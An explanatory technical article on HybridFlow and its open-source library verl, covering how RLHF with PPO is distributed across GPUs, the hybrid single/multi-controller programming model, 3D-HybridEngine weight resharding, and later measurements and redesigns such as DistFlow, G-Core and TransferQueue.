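# HybridFlow: the RLHF training system behind veRL, its programming model, weight resharding and measured speed

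## What RLHF demands of a training system

HybridFlow is a software system for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a large language model on rewards that represent human preferences. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance developed it. *HybridFlow* (Sheng et al., 2024) explains how the system spreads RLHF over many GPUs and reports 1.53 to 20.57 times the throughput of three earlier systems.

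The EuroSys conference on computer systems accepted Sheng and colleagues' paper in August 2024 and took place in Rotterdam from 30 March to 3 April 2025. ByteDance's research site lists the paper under 2 October 2024. The code is available as an open-source library, veRL (for Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning, after ByteDance's cloud business), now spelled verl. Its developers still describe it as the open-source version of HybridFlow, though they have added a great deal since. In January 2026 they moved it from the Volcano Engine account on GitHub to one of its own.

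### One iteration of PPO

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Those scores then steer the language model. The usual algorithm for this last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs four models, each of them possibly a full-size language model:

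- the actor, which is the model in training and also writes the responses it learns from;
- the critic, which predicts how much reward a response will go on to earn;
- the reference policy, a frozen copy of the actor as it was before RLHF;
- the reward model, which scores finished responses.

Each iteration begins with the generation stage, in which the actor generates a response to each prompt in a batch, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the preparation stage, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model each run a single forward pass over the finished text to compute predicted values, token log-probabilities and a score, respectively. Simple arithmetic turns these into an "advantage" for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. In the training stage, the actor and the critic run forward and backward passes over the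 batch and update their weights.

The reference policy is there to limit drift. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, write the quantity that the actor should maximise, for a prompt x and a response y, as

r(x, y) − β · log( π_actor(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, each π is the probability that a model assigns to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average the penalty grows as the actor moves away from its starting point, which makes it costly for the actor to wander into regions where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

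The stages take very different amounts of time. Generating a 1,024-token response takes about 1,024 sequential forward passes of the actor, while scoring it takes one pass of the reward model. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a set-up in which generation is about a fifth of the computation but can take a large part of the time. Each pass reads the model's weights from memory to produce only one token per response, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of generation. Training processes all the tokens of a response together, so it is limited by the arithmetic speed of the chips instead. Hu and colleagues found that generation took 80% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *NeMo-Aligner* that generation took 35.8 of the 53.7 seconds in a step with a 70-billion-parameter actor and an equally large critic on 96 GPUs.

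### What has to fit in GPU memory

Systems engineers distinguish three things a model may be doing, which differ largely in how much memory they need. One is training, which consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. During training, the GPUs must hold the weights, a gradient for each weight, and the optimizer's running statistics. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on memory use in large-scale training, counts 16 bytes per parameter for these, including 12 for the optimizer. A model with 7.5 billion parameters therefore needs 120 GB, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass.

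"Inference" here means a single forward pass over existing text. Only the weights have to stay in memory, and they take 15 GB for the same model at two bytes per parameter. The reference policy and the reward model only do inference. Four models of this size would thus need about 270 GB, nearly all of it for the actor and the critic. Each GPU in the HybridFlow experiments had 80 GB.

Generation needs GPU memory for the model's weights and a key-value cache. In every layer, a language model relates each new token to all the earlier ones using two vectors per earlier token, a key and a value. The cache stores these vectors so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step, but it grows with every token of every response in progress. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters (32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, two bytes per number), the cache takes half a megabyte per token, or about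 1 GB for a prompt and response totaling 2,048 tokens. Anything else held in GPU memory during generation reduces the number of responses the actor can generate at once.

### Dividing a model over eight GPUs

Suppose we want to train the 7.5-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on every GPU, gives each copy an eighth of the batch, and then averages the gradients across copies. This fails here because each copy needs 120 GB.

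Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside every layer into eight slices, one per GPU. Each GPU holds 15 GB of model state, but the GPUs have to combine partial results in every layer, which requires very fast links. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. With 32 layers, the first GPU holds layers 1 to 4, the second holds layers 5 to 8, and so on, and each passes its output to the next. This requires little communication, but GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

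Using all three together is called 3D parallelism. Engineers write a layout as p-t-d, where p is the number of pipeline stages, t the number of tensor slices and d the number of complete copies. Multiplying the three gives the number of GPUs. A 1-4-2 layout on eight GPUs has no pipeline, slices each layer four ways and keeps two copies of the model. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library, uses 3D parallelism.

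ZeRO (the "zero redundancy optimizer") is a form of data parallelism that removes the duplication. *ZeRO++* (2023), a later paper on the method, distinguishes three stages. The first splits only the optimizer's statistics among the GPUs, the second also splits the gradients, and the third also splits the weights. In the example, memory per GPU falls from 120 GB to about 41, 28 and 15 GB respectively. Stage 3 (ZeRO-3) requires more communication between GPUs. In every training iteration, they must collect the full weights twice, layer by layer, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and then sum and redistribute the gradients. PyTorch's fully sharded data parallel (FSDP) uses the same idea.

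No single layout of models across GPUs suits every stage of RLHF. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a 7-billion-parameter actor on eight GPUs. Training may need one copy split into eight partitions, while generation runs faster with four copies split into two partitions each. Using both layouts requires redistributing the actor's weights among the GPUs in every iteration, which adds overhead.

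### A graph of distributed programs

*RLlib Flow* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed treating distributed reinforcement learning as a dataflow, a graph whose nodes are computations and whose edges are the data passed between them. PPO's graph has six nodes: one for generation, three for preparation and two for training.

When the networks were small, a node could be one process on one machine. In RLHF each node is a program that runs on many GPUs, with its own layout and internal communication. An edge between two nodes therefore becomes a many-to-many transfer whose pattern depends on the layouts at both ends. For example, if the actor runs as four copies on two GPUs each and writes 1,024 responses, each copy holds 256 of them. If the critic runs as two copies, each split over four GPUs, then each critic copy must gather 512 responses from two actor copies, and all four of its GPUs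 need the same 512.

The graph also changes because researchers keep altering the algorithm. ReMax drops the critic and adds a second generation pass. Safe-RLHF adds a cost model, which scores responses for safety, and an extra loss term for the actor. A system that hard-codes PPO's six nodes will need rewriting to support either algorithm.

### One controller or many

An RLHF training system has to assign work to each GPU and schedule it. Under a single controller, one process holds the whole program and sends instructions to all the workers, so the code reads like an ordinary sequential program. The library introduced in *RLlib* (2017) follows this pattern but also lets a worker hand parts of its task to its own sub-workers. This design was practical for RLlib because its networks, as Sheng and colleagues point out, took up a few hundred megabytes at most.

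A single controller adds dispatch overhead, which Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues analysed in *Pathways* (2022) when they built a single-controller system for Google's TPU chips. The central process reaches its workers over the datacentre network, which is typically about ten times slower than the PCIe link between a host computer and its own accelerators. Bookkeeping adds to the delay, because a connection between a computation split into M pieces and another split into N becomes M × N edges if the controller tracks every piece. With thousands of pieces on each side, that is millions of edges.

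Multi-controller systems avoid both problems. Every device has its own controller, all the devices that share a model run the same program, and instructions travel only over the local link. PyTorch and Megatron-LM work like this, as do most systems for training and serving language models. But coordinating several models is difficult because no process tracks the whole system. The actor's program must contain explicit commands to send its responses to the critic and the reward model, and their programs must contain matching commands to receive them at the right points. Communication code is therefore nested inside computation code, and changing one model's inputs requires changing the programs of the models it exchanges data with. In the *HybridFlow Programming Guide*, Chi Zhang, one of HybridFlow's authors, accepts that this arrangement gives the best speed for an algorithm that never changes,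 but argues that it makes code hard to reuse, since a PPO loop written around FSDP cannot simply switch to Megatron-LM.

How much a single controller slows a system depends on the length of the jobs it hands out. Barham and colleagues reduced the overhead by tracking each divided computation as one unit and by preparing later steps before earlier ones had finished. With those measures, their single controller matched a multi-controller system once each computation lasted at least 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs, or 35 milliseconds on 2,048. Individual operations inside a language model are often far shorter than that, but a whole node of the RLHF graph can take seconds. In the NeMo-Aligner timings above, computing log-probabilities took 4 seconds and the training stage 8.5. HybridFlow therefore uses one controller to coordinate the models and many controllers within each model. It runs on Ray,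 a general-purpose framework that was about ten times slower per computation than Pathways in Barham and colleagues' tests (on different hardware), but that overhead is still small for jobs that last seconds.

### The three rival systems in 2024

The HybridFlow paper compares its system with Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, the community project OpenRLHF and NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner, and describes all three as multi-controller systems. The table follows the paper's description of the versions tested. "Resharding" means redistributing weights or data when the next step divides them across the GPUs differently.

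| System and version | Parallelism | Actor's weights | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | ZeRO for training, tensor parallelism for generation | One copy, with resharding between the two stages | All models on the same GPUs |
| OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | ZeRO for training, tensor parallelism for generation | Two copies on different GPUs | Each model on its own GPUs |
| NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 3D parallelism for both | One copy, with the same layout in both stages | Actor with reference policy; critic with reward model |

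The last column reflects a disagreement about whether models should share GPUs. Models that share GPUs (colocated models) take turns, so no GPU has to wait for another model's output, but they compete for memory. Hu and colleagues put OpenRLHF's models on separate GPUs because, they argued, the other models in DeepSpeed-Chat left too little memory for large batches during generation. Models on separate GPUs (disaggregated models) can run at the same time, but the critic's GPUs are idle while the actor generates. NeMo-Aligner combined the two approaches, with the actor and reference policy on one group of GPUs and the critic and reward model on another. Because the actor and reference policy have the same architecture, Shen and colleagues kept the reference weights in CPU memory and swapped them in when needed. They also advised users to size the two groups so that scoring by the critic and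 reward model takes about as long as the work on the actor's GPUs.

The table is a little unfair to two of the systems. OpenRLHF's own paper documents options to put the actor with the reference policy and the critic with the reward model, so users had more than one choice of placement. According to Sheng and colleagues, NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 lacked a key-value cache, which makes generation much slower. The version that Shen and colleagues describe, presumably a later release, has one and can also switch to pure tensor parallelism for generation when memory allows.

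All of this is now out of date. OpenRLHF reorganised its code around a single controller in April 2025. That same month, vLLM (2025), the project behind OpenRLHF's generation engine, described running all of OpenRLHF's models on one shared group of GPUs. OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation* now recommends this arrangement for most workloads. According to the project notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining NeMo-Aligner on 15 May 2025 and directs users to a newer library, NeMo RL.

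## Writing an RLHF algorithm with one controller and many workers

HybridFlow uses a central process to coordinate the nodes of the RLHF graph, but not the operations inside each node. PPO has only six nodes, so the central process has few commands to send. Sheng and colleagues say that one large language model inside a node can have up to billions of operators (single steps such as a matrix multiplication), far too many for the central process to dispatch.

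The split also divides the labour. In a 2025 NeurIPS talk, *What's Now and Next for veRL?*, Wang Zhang described algorithm researchers working on the central script while machine-learning engineers optimise the distributed code beneath it.

### Worker classes and transfer protocols

A worker is a process that runs one GPU's share of a model. In HybridFlow, the base class `3DParallelWorker` loads the weights onto the GPUs and sets up the GPU groups that 3D parallelism needs. `FSDPWorker` and `ZeROWorker` do the same for FSDP and ZeRO. Each of the four models in PPO has its own class, which inherits from one of these base classes and adds that model's operations. The actor's class has `generate_sequences` and `update_actor`, for example, and the critic's has `compute_values` and `update_critic`. Much of the code inside these methods can come from existing libraries. Sheng and colleagues note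 that `update_actor` does much the same computation as Megatron-LM's pretraining scripts.

The programmer puts a Python decorator, `@register`, above each of these methods to specify a transfer protocol, so the methods themselves contain no code for exchanging data with another model. A transfer protocol consists of a distribute function, which divides the method's input among the model's GPUs, and a collect function, which assembles the output. Each protocol depends only on the layout of its own model, so five kinds of layout require five protocols, rather than separate code for each of the 25 pairings of sender and receiver layouts.

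The protocol for 3D parallelism is `3D_PROTO`. Its distribute function splits the batch into one part per copy of the model, then sends each part to all the GPUs that hold that copy, because they work on the same examples. Its collect function takes the output from one GPU per copy, the one with the first tensor slice of the last pipeline stage, and joins these outputs into one batch. Earlier pipeline stages don't have the final output, and the other GPUs in the last stage hold duplicates of it.

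Other protocols are simpler. `ONE_TO_ALL` gives every worker the same input, which suits tasks like loading a model, and `DP_PROTO` handles plain data parallelism. Sheng and colleagues mention eight protocols, though their appendix lists six. Users can add their own by writing the two functions.

The released library, verl, called these protocols "dispatch methods". In the notes for version 0.6, its developers described writing a separate method for each parallelism strategy as "not scalable". The `@register` decorator remains, but a worker now declares how its GPUs are grouped, and one general function works out how to split and collect the data.

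The user also has to choose which GPUs each model runs on, by passing each model class a `ResourcePool` object that represents a set of GPUs. Models with the same pool take turns using its GPUs, while models with different pools run on separate GPUs, since Sheng and colleagues assume that pools never overlap.

### From the actor to the critic in six steps

Take the earlier example again, in which four copies of the actor hold 256 responses each and two copies of the critic need 512 each. Sheng and colleagues break the transfer into six steps:

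- **Steps 1 to 3.** The controller calls `generate_sequences` on the actor. It immediately gets back futures, which are references to results that may not exist yet. The actor's collect function gathers four of them, one from each copy.
- **Step 4.** The controller sends the futures to the critic as the input to `compute_values`.
- **Step 5.** The critic's distribute function assigns two futures to each of the critic's two copies.
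- **Step 6.** Once the responses exist, each of the critic's GPUs fetches the ones that it needs.

In this design, the controller handles only references to the data. The responses themselves go from the actor's GPUs to the critic's, "avoiding any central bottleneck", in the paper's words.

Futures also let the controller call the critic, the reference policy and the reward model while the actor is still generating. If those models are on separate GPUs, each starts as soon as its input arrives and they run in parallel, but if they share GPUs, they run one after another in the order of the calls. The script is the same in both cases, so a user can try a different placement without changing the algorithm.

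### PPO in eight lines

In slightly simplified form, PPO looks like this:

```
for prompts in dataset:
    data = actor.generate_sequences(prompts)
    data = critic.compute_values(data)
    data = reference.compute_ref_log_prob(data)
    data = reward.compute_reward(data)
    data = compute_advantage(data, algorithm)
    critic.update_critic(data, loss=algorithm)
    actor.update_actor(data, loss=algorithm)
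```

Six of the eight lines call a model, one for each node of PPO's graph. `compute_advantage` only does arithmetic and doesn't run a model.

ReMax replaces the critic's predictions with a second response to each prompt, for which the actor always picks the most probable next token. The reward for that response serves as a baseline: the actor learns from how much better or worse its ordinary response scored. Both lines that call the critic disappear and one line is new:

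```
for prompts in dataset:
    data = actor.generate_sequences(prompts)
    data["baseline"] = actor.generate_sequences(prompts, do_sample=False)
    data = reference.compute_ref_log_prob(data)
    data = reward.compute_reward(data)
    data = compute_advantage(data, algorithm)
    actor.update_actor(data, loss=algorithm)
```

Safe-RLHF keeps all of PPO and adds five lines. Two come before the loop:

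```
cost = RewardWorker(cost_config, resource_pool)
algorithm = "safe-rlhf"
```

The other three go inside it, ahead of the steps that use their results:

```
    data = cost.compute_cost(data)
    pretrain_loss = actor.compute_loss(pretrain_batch)
    data["pretrain_loss"] = pretrain_loss
```

The cost model can reuse the reward model's class because it also takes a finished response and returns a score. The pretraining loss measures how well the actor still predicts ordinary text. Adding it to the actor's objective helps the actor keep that ability during RLHF.

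These examples show that the interface can express three algorithms concisely. They are weaker evidence that it speeds up researchers' work. The line counts leave out the mathematics specific to each algorithm, which someone still has to write in `compute_advantage` and the loss functions. Sheng and colleagues did not conduct a user study. They ran OpenRLHF on all three algorithms for their speed comparison but don't report how much code that took, which would have been a useful point of reference.

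The library's later growth is some evidence that its programming model makes algorithms easier to write. verl now lists at least ten, including ReMax and several variants of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several responses to the same prompt. But speed and support for new models probably also attracted contributors.

### Data through the controller

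The released library moved data differently from the six steps. verl packs each batch into a container called `DataProto`, and verl's *TransferQueue Data System* (2026) explains that all of these containers had to pass through the central trainer process. This controller collected each model's output, joined the parts, split them again and sent them to the next model. It is unclear whether the version that Sheng and colleagues measured did the same.

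It would hardly have mattered in HybridFlow's experiments. A batch of 1,024 prompt-response pairs, with 1,024 tokens in each prompt and each response, contains about 2.1 million tokens. One eight-byte number per token comes to 17 MB, and a controller can easily handle a few such sets. Batches have since become much larger, partly because GRPO needs several responses per prompt and partly because reasoning models write longer responses.

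In *DistFlow*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed one GRPO step in verl and in their own system on 32 GPUs, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each machine had a batch of 512, with eight responses per prompt and a length setting of 8,192 tokens for input and output.

| Seconds in one GRPO step | verl | DistFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Moving data between steps | 101.7 | 10.4 |
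| Other overhead | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 192.3 | 91.9 |

The two systems spent almost the same time computing, so the difference comes from time spent outside computation. Dispatch, in which verl's controller sends data to the workers, accounts for 83.2 of the 101.7 seconds. The worst case was the reference policy, where the controller spent 25.3 seconds sending data for a computation that took 7.3 seconds.

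DistFlow has no central controller. The user describes the algorithm as a graph in a configuration file, software turns the graph into a list of tasks, and a worker on every GPU goes through its own list. If two consecutive steps use the same number of model copies, each worker keeps its data in a local cache. Data has to move only when the number of copies changes, which happened once in the profiled step. DistFlow still builds on HybridFlow's `3DParallelWorker` class.

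A single step is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues don't give the model size or the version of verl for it. In their main tests, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters on up to 128 GPUs, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Both systems used the same generation and training libraries. DistFlow's throughput was 1.09 to 1.64 times verl's on PPO and up to 2.62 times on GRPO. The gap grew with the number of GPUs and the length of the text. With the 7-billion-parameter model, DistFlow's throughput rose from 1.48 times verl's at a context of 8,000 tokens to 2.03 times at 64,000. verl also ran out of memory with the 72-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, but DistFlow completed the same job.

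These results call for some caution because Wang and colleagues developed DistFlow, released it as a competing library called siiRL, and chose the test settings. The largest gains also don't represent a typical run. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 20 epochs on 32 GPUs, DistFlow cut the total time by 21%, a speed-up of about 1.27 times. Part of DistFlow's advantage also has little to do with central control. For instance, it balances long and short responses across GPUs, which raised its speed-up over a stripped-down version of itself from 1.38 to 1.58 times at the largest batch size.

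Still, the profile is hard to reconcile with the claim that the design avoids a central bottleneck, at least for verl as users ran it. The argument that central control adds little overhead holds for commands, which are few and small, but not for data, whose volume grows with the batch size, the response length and the number of values the algorithm stores for each token.

### Several controllers

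Engineers at Tencent reached a similar conclusion from work on images and video. In *G-Core*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025) consider a batch of 1,024 samples with 32 high-resolution images each. The images alone would need at least 768 GB of the controller's memory. Even a machine with 2,048 GB could run out, because buffers for swapping models in and out typically use half of that, and copying the data takes up more.

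They also object that one controller moves the whole system from one stage to the next at once. This is awkward for dynamic sampling, which discards prompts if the actor gets every response right or every response wrong, and then generates replacements. Some GPUs could start on the replacements while others are still scoring.

G-Core instead runs several controllers in parallel, each responsible for part of the data and directing its workers much as HybridFlow's controller does. Sheng and colleagues had argued that programs with many controllers are hard to write and maintain. Wu and colleagues reject this, saying that experienced engineers do not find such programs especially difficult. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) make the same point from their own experience in *WeChat-YATT*, a later paper from the same group.

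Neither side has measured how long programmers take or how many mistakes they make. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because a design that is easy enough for Tencent's systems engineers could still put off researchers. HybridFlow's central script is mainly for researchers who want to change an algorithm without learning how the GPUs communicate.

The speed comparison with verl in WeChat-YATT is of little use for judging controllers. WeChat-YATT took 59.2% less time to train than verl with a small reward model and 20.0% less with a very large one. In both tests, verl kept the reward model and the actor on separate GPUs, while WeChat-YATT let them take turns using all the GPUs. The Tencent engineers attribute the gains mainly to this difference.

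### TransferQueue

verl's developers conceded the main point in January 2026, in a blog post on version 0.7. They called it a major limitation that the central trainer handled both control and data, and added that images, video and audio made the problem worse. So did router replay, a technique for models that send each token through only some of their parts: it records which parts the model used during generation so that training can use the same ones, and this means sending large tensors (arrays of numbers) with every sample.

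The developers had already tried one remedy, the object store in Ray, the framework underneath verl. Processes can leave data there for one another and pass around references to it. This seems similar to the futures in the original paper, but it performed poorly. According to the developers, the store lacked optimisations for tensors and could not send a worker only the columns of data it needed.

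Their new solution is TransferQueue, which grew out of AsyncFlow, a training system that Han and colleagues presented in July 2025. TransferQueue treats a batch as a table with a row for each sample and a column for each kind of data, such as responses or rewards. Storage units, which can be spread over many machines, hold the table in CPU memory by default. A separate process tracks which entries are ready and which tasks have already used them. Each worker method fetches the entries it needs at the start and stores its results at the end, so the central trainer passes only instructions and metadata (a description of where the data is).

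The algorithm's script therefore looks much as it did before. The transfer from actor to critic is also closer to the six steps in the paper, because only references go through the controller. However, the critic now gets its data from a storage layer instead of directly from the actor's GPUs.

TransferQueue's developers reported in April 2026 that it improved end-to-end performance by 49.1% in multimodal training (training on images or other media as well as text) on 128 H100 GPUs. verl's release notes for version 0.8 mention a speed-up of "up to 2x" for multimodal training on 128 GPUs. Both figures come from the people who built the system, and both are for the kind of data that burdened the old controller most, so text-only training may gain less.

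Version 0.8 added a trainer based on TransferQueue for runs that alternate between generation and training, and the developers told users of the old PPO script to switch to it. They left an asynchronous version, which runs generation and training at the same time, for the next release. The library has since reached version 0.9.1, and its developers still describe it as having a hybrid controller.

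DistFlow's measurements almost certainly predate these changes, because its main tests used version 0.8.5 of the vLLM generation engine, whereas verl 0.7 uses vLLM 0.12. verl has also begun to send batches without padding, the filler that brings short responses up to a common length. This may matter a great deal for the profile above, because answers to GSM8K problems are usually far shorter than 8,192 tokens, so much of what the controller sent was probably padding.

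## Moving the actor's weights between training and generation

Training the actor and generating with it take 58.9% of a HybridFlow iteration, according to Sheng and colleagues, and the two jobs work best with different ways of splitting the model across GPUs. Arithmetic speed limits training, so it helps to split the model many ways, which spreads out the arithmetic, gradients and optimizer state. Memory bandwidth limits generation instead. With the model split eight ways, each GPU does a small part of the work in every layer and then has to combine its result with those of seven others. Splitting the model fewer ways and running more copies of it usually produces more tokens per second.

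For an actor with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, switching between the training and generation layouts means moving 140 GB of weights per iteration. Sheng and colleagues, citing OpenRLHF's developers, report that this takes up to 36.4% of the iteration time when the two stages run on different GPUs. NeMo-Aligner avoided the transfer by using one layout for both stages, but this made generation slower. HybridFlow's 3D-HybridEngine runs both stages on the same GPUs, each with its own layout, and is designed to move as few weights as possible between them.

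### Two layouts on one set of GPUs

The training layout is p-t-d, as before. The generation layout has four numbers, p_g-t_g-d_g-d. Here p_g is the number of pipeline stages, t_g is the number of tensor slices, and d_g is the number of generation copies that replace each of the d training copies. Both layouts use the same GPUs, so p × t × d = p_g × t_g × d_g × d, which gives

d_g = pt / (p_g t_g)

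If eight GPUs train with layout 1-4-2 and generation needs only two slices per copy, then d_g = 4/2 = 2. The generation layout is 1-2-2-2, with four copies of the model instead of two. Within each training copy, d_g GPUs from different generation copies form a micro data-parallel group.

One iteration then runs as follows:

1. The GPUs in each micro data-parallel group exchange the weights from the last update, until each GPU has the part it needs for generation.
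2. Each generation copy receives its share of the prompts and writes the responses.
3. The GPUs in each group exchange their responses, because all the GPUs in a training copy work on the same examples.
4. The engine divides the weights for training again.
5. The actor computes its loss and updates its weights.

### Which GPUs end up with useless weights

How much the GPUs have to send depends on how they are grouped in step 1. The table shows what GPUs 1 to 4 need in each stage, with the quarters of the model labeled A, B, C and D. GPUs 5 to 8 repeat the pattern.

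| GPU | Training | Generation, ordinary grouping | Generation, HybridFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | B | C, D | A, B |
| 3 | C | A, B | C, D |
| 4 | D | C, D | C, D |

Ordinary grouping builds each generation copy from neighbouring GPUs, so GPUs 1 and 2 form one copy and GPUs 3 and 4 another. GPU 2 then has quarter B from training but needs C and D for generation. It has to keep B in memory throughout generation because training will need it again. GPU 3 has the same problem with C, and the same thing happens on GPUs 6 and 7 in the other half.

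HybridFlow instead groups GPUs at regular intervals, here every second one (t/t_g = 2). GPUs 1 and 3 hold one copy of the model, and GPUs 2 and 4 hold another. Each GPU's training quarter is then part of the half it needs for generation. GPUs 1 and 2 only have to exchange copies of A and B, and GPUs 3 and 4 copies of C and D. All four pairs on the eight GPUs can do this at the same time.

### How much each GPU receives

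These exchanges are all-gather operations, in which each of n GPUs starts with a different piece and finishes with all of them. If the pieces make up a model of size M, each GPU receives (n − 1)/n of M.

DeepSpeed-Chat splits the weights over all tpd GPUs, so each one receives (tpd − 1)/tpd × M. With ordinary grouping, which Sheng and colleagues call HybridFlow-V, the exchange covers only the tp GPUs of one training copy, and each receives (tp − 1)/tp × M. In HybridFlow the exchange covers only a micro data-parallel group. Each GPU gets one piece of size M/tp from each of the d_g − 1 others:

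(d_g − 1)/tp × M = (tp − t_g p_g)/(t_g p_g tp) × M

In the paper's accounting, the first two designs assemble the whole model on every GPU before cutting it up, so weight memory peaks at M. HybridFlow never needs more than the generation slice, M/(t_g p_g). For a 7-billion-parameter model, M is 14 GB, and the eight-GPU example works out like this:

| GB per GPU | DeepSpeed-Chat | Ordinary grouping | HybridFlow |
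|---|---|---|---|
| Weights received | 12.25 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Peak weight memory | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Redundant training weights | 1.75 | 3.5 (on four of the eight GPUs) | 0 |

HybridFlow's formula doesn't contain d, so adding training copies does not increase the traffic per GPU. In this example, each HybridFlow exchange is also between neighbouring GPUs, which are normally in the same machine, while DeepSpeed-Chat's exchange spans all the machines. This matters because the GPUs in the HybridFlow experiments had 600 GB/s links inside a machine but only 25 GB/s (200 gigabits per second) between machines.

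The advantage over ordinary grouping shrinks as generation uses fewer slices. If every GPU generates with a complete copy of the model, t_g p_g is 1 and the two formulas are identical. Each GPU then has to receive all the weights it doesn't already hold, however the GPUs are grouped.

### "Zero redundancy" and the two buffers

Sheng and colleagues describe the result as "zero memory redundancy", but it is unclear whether their implementation achieves this. It keeps the training and generation weights in separate buffers. The generation buffer moves to CPU memory during training and returns to the GPU for the transition, and both buffers are used during generation.

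This fits the table if the generation buffer holds only the weights a GPU doesn't already have. GPU 1 would then hold A in one buffer and B in the other, for 7 GB in total. However, the engine "concatenates" the weights it collects, which may mean that the generation buffer holds both A and B. GPU 1 would then hold A twice and use 10.5 GB. The paper doesn't say which is correct.

Either way, the claim covers only weights in GPU memory. The CPU holds extra weights during training, and the optimizer's statistics use more memory than anything in the table. At 12 bytes per parameter, they take 21 GB per GPU in this layout if each training copy keeps its own set. Sheng and colleagues kept these statistics on the GPUs in their speed comparisons.

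### Measured transition and generation times

HybridFlow cut the transition time by an average of 55.2%, or 11.7 seconds, compared with the rival systems. The largest cut was 89.1%, or 78.2 seconds, for a 70-billion-parameter model, which works out to a drop from about 88 seconds to about 10. HybridFlow's transition time also stayed roughly constant as the cluster grew, as the formula predicts.

The 89.1% cut is relative to OpenRLHF, which kept two copies of the actor on different GPUs and had to synchronise them. The largest cut relative to DeepSpeed-Chat, which reshards on the same GPUs as HybridFlow does, was 71.2%. Some of the difference probably comes from how the other systems gather weights. To avoid running out of memory, they collected them layer by layer in many separate operations, whereas HybridFlow needs one operation per group. In discussing these timings, Sheng and colleagues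 compare HybridFlow only with other systems, not with HybridFlow-V, so it is hard to tell how much the new grouping contributes by itself.

A separate experiment tested whether generation really benefits from its own layout. On 16 GPUs, with a training layout of 1-8-2 and all models sharing the GPUs, Sheng and colleagues varied t_g from 8 down to 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the formulas above give these amounts:

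| t_g | Generation copies | Weights per GPU | Received per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.75 GB | 0 GB |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 GB | 1.75 GB |
| 2 | 8 | 7 GB | 5.25 GB |
| 1 | 16 | 14 GB | 12.25 GB |

Keeping the training layout (t_g = 8) avoids any transfer but gave the slowest generation. Reducing t_g to 2 cut generation latency by 60.3% for this model. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the best setting was t_g = 4, which cut latency by 36.4%.

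Lowering t_g further didn't help. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the larger key-value cache that a smaller t_g requires on each GPU. Each response does take up more cache per GPU, since a GPU working alone must hold all of the response's keys and values. But each GPU also handles fewer responses, so the total cache per GPU stays the same for a fixed batch. The weights are probably the constraint. Going from t_g = 2 to t_g = 1 doubles them to 14 GB per GPU, which leaves less room for the cache and gives the GPU more data to read on every pass.

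### How verl shares GPUs now

verl's package page still advertises resharding with the 3D-HybridEngine, but at least one common set-up now works differently. A code walkthrough, *How do the FSDP actor and the vLLM rollout share the same GPUs?*, follows an actor with about 9 billion parameters on four GPUs. FSDP trains it in four shards, and the vLLM engine generates with a complete copy on each GPU.

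Training and generation run as separate processes that take turns using GPU memory. When generation ends, vLLM discards its weights and cache. Before the next round of generation, the GPUs gather the updated model one parameter at a time. The vLLM process on each GPU reads the full parameters directly from the training process's GPU memory, in batches of, for example, 512 MB.

This avoids the memory peak in the paper's table because the full model exists only inside vLLM. Each GPU still stores a quarter of the model twice, once in its training shard and once in vLLM's full copy. HybridFlow's grouping wouldn't reduce the traffic here, since generation does not split the model.

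In version 0.7, verl's developers removed the mode in which workers generated responses for a whole batch offline, and made a generation server the default. Clients send it one request per sample, and the server batches the waiting requests. This suits agents, whose responses stop and start as they call tools. It also lets verl use vLLM and similar engines without altering their internals, whereas HybridFlow replaced vLLM's cache manager.

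### Back to separate GPUs

The 3D-HybridEngine is based on the premise that training and generation should share GPUs. Reasoning models have weakened the case for sharing because their responses vary widely in length. If one response is ten times as long as is typical, most of the GPUs finish early and wait. HybridFlow's experiments could not show this problem because they forced every response to 1,024 tokens to be fair to the older systems.

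*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which generation takes between 70% and over 90% of a training step when training waits for all the responses. In the paper's own measurements, generation took 49%, rising to 58% with longer reasoning.

Asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. This reduces the time GPUs sit idle waiting for the longest responses, but the actor learns from responses generated by an older version of itself, which can make learning slower or less stable. verl (2025) introduced a prototype in version 0.5, where generation runs one step behind training. In verl's *Recipe* for this method, a run with a 7-billion-parameter model took 15 hours 34 minutes, compared with 19 hours 18 minutes on shared GPUs.

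A fully asynchronous trainer, contributed by engineers at Meituan, goes further. It passes on samples as they finish, lets a limited share of them be out of date, and can interrupt a long response to load new weights before continuing it. verl's *Recipe* for this trainer reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, with responses of up to 28,000 tokens:

| 400 training steps | Time | Final accuracy (AIME 2024) |
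|---|---|---|
| Shared GPUs, synchronous | 40 h 48 min | 29.6% |
| Separate GPUs, streaming only | 25 h 53 min | 26.0% |
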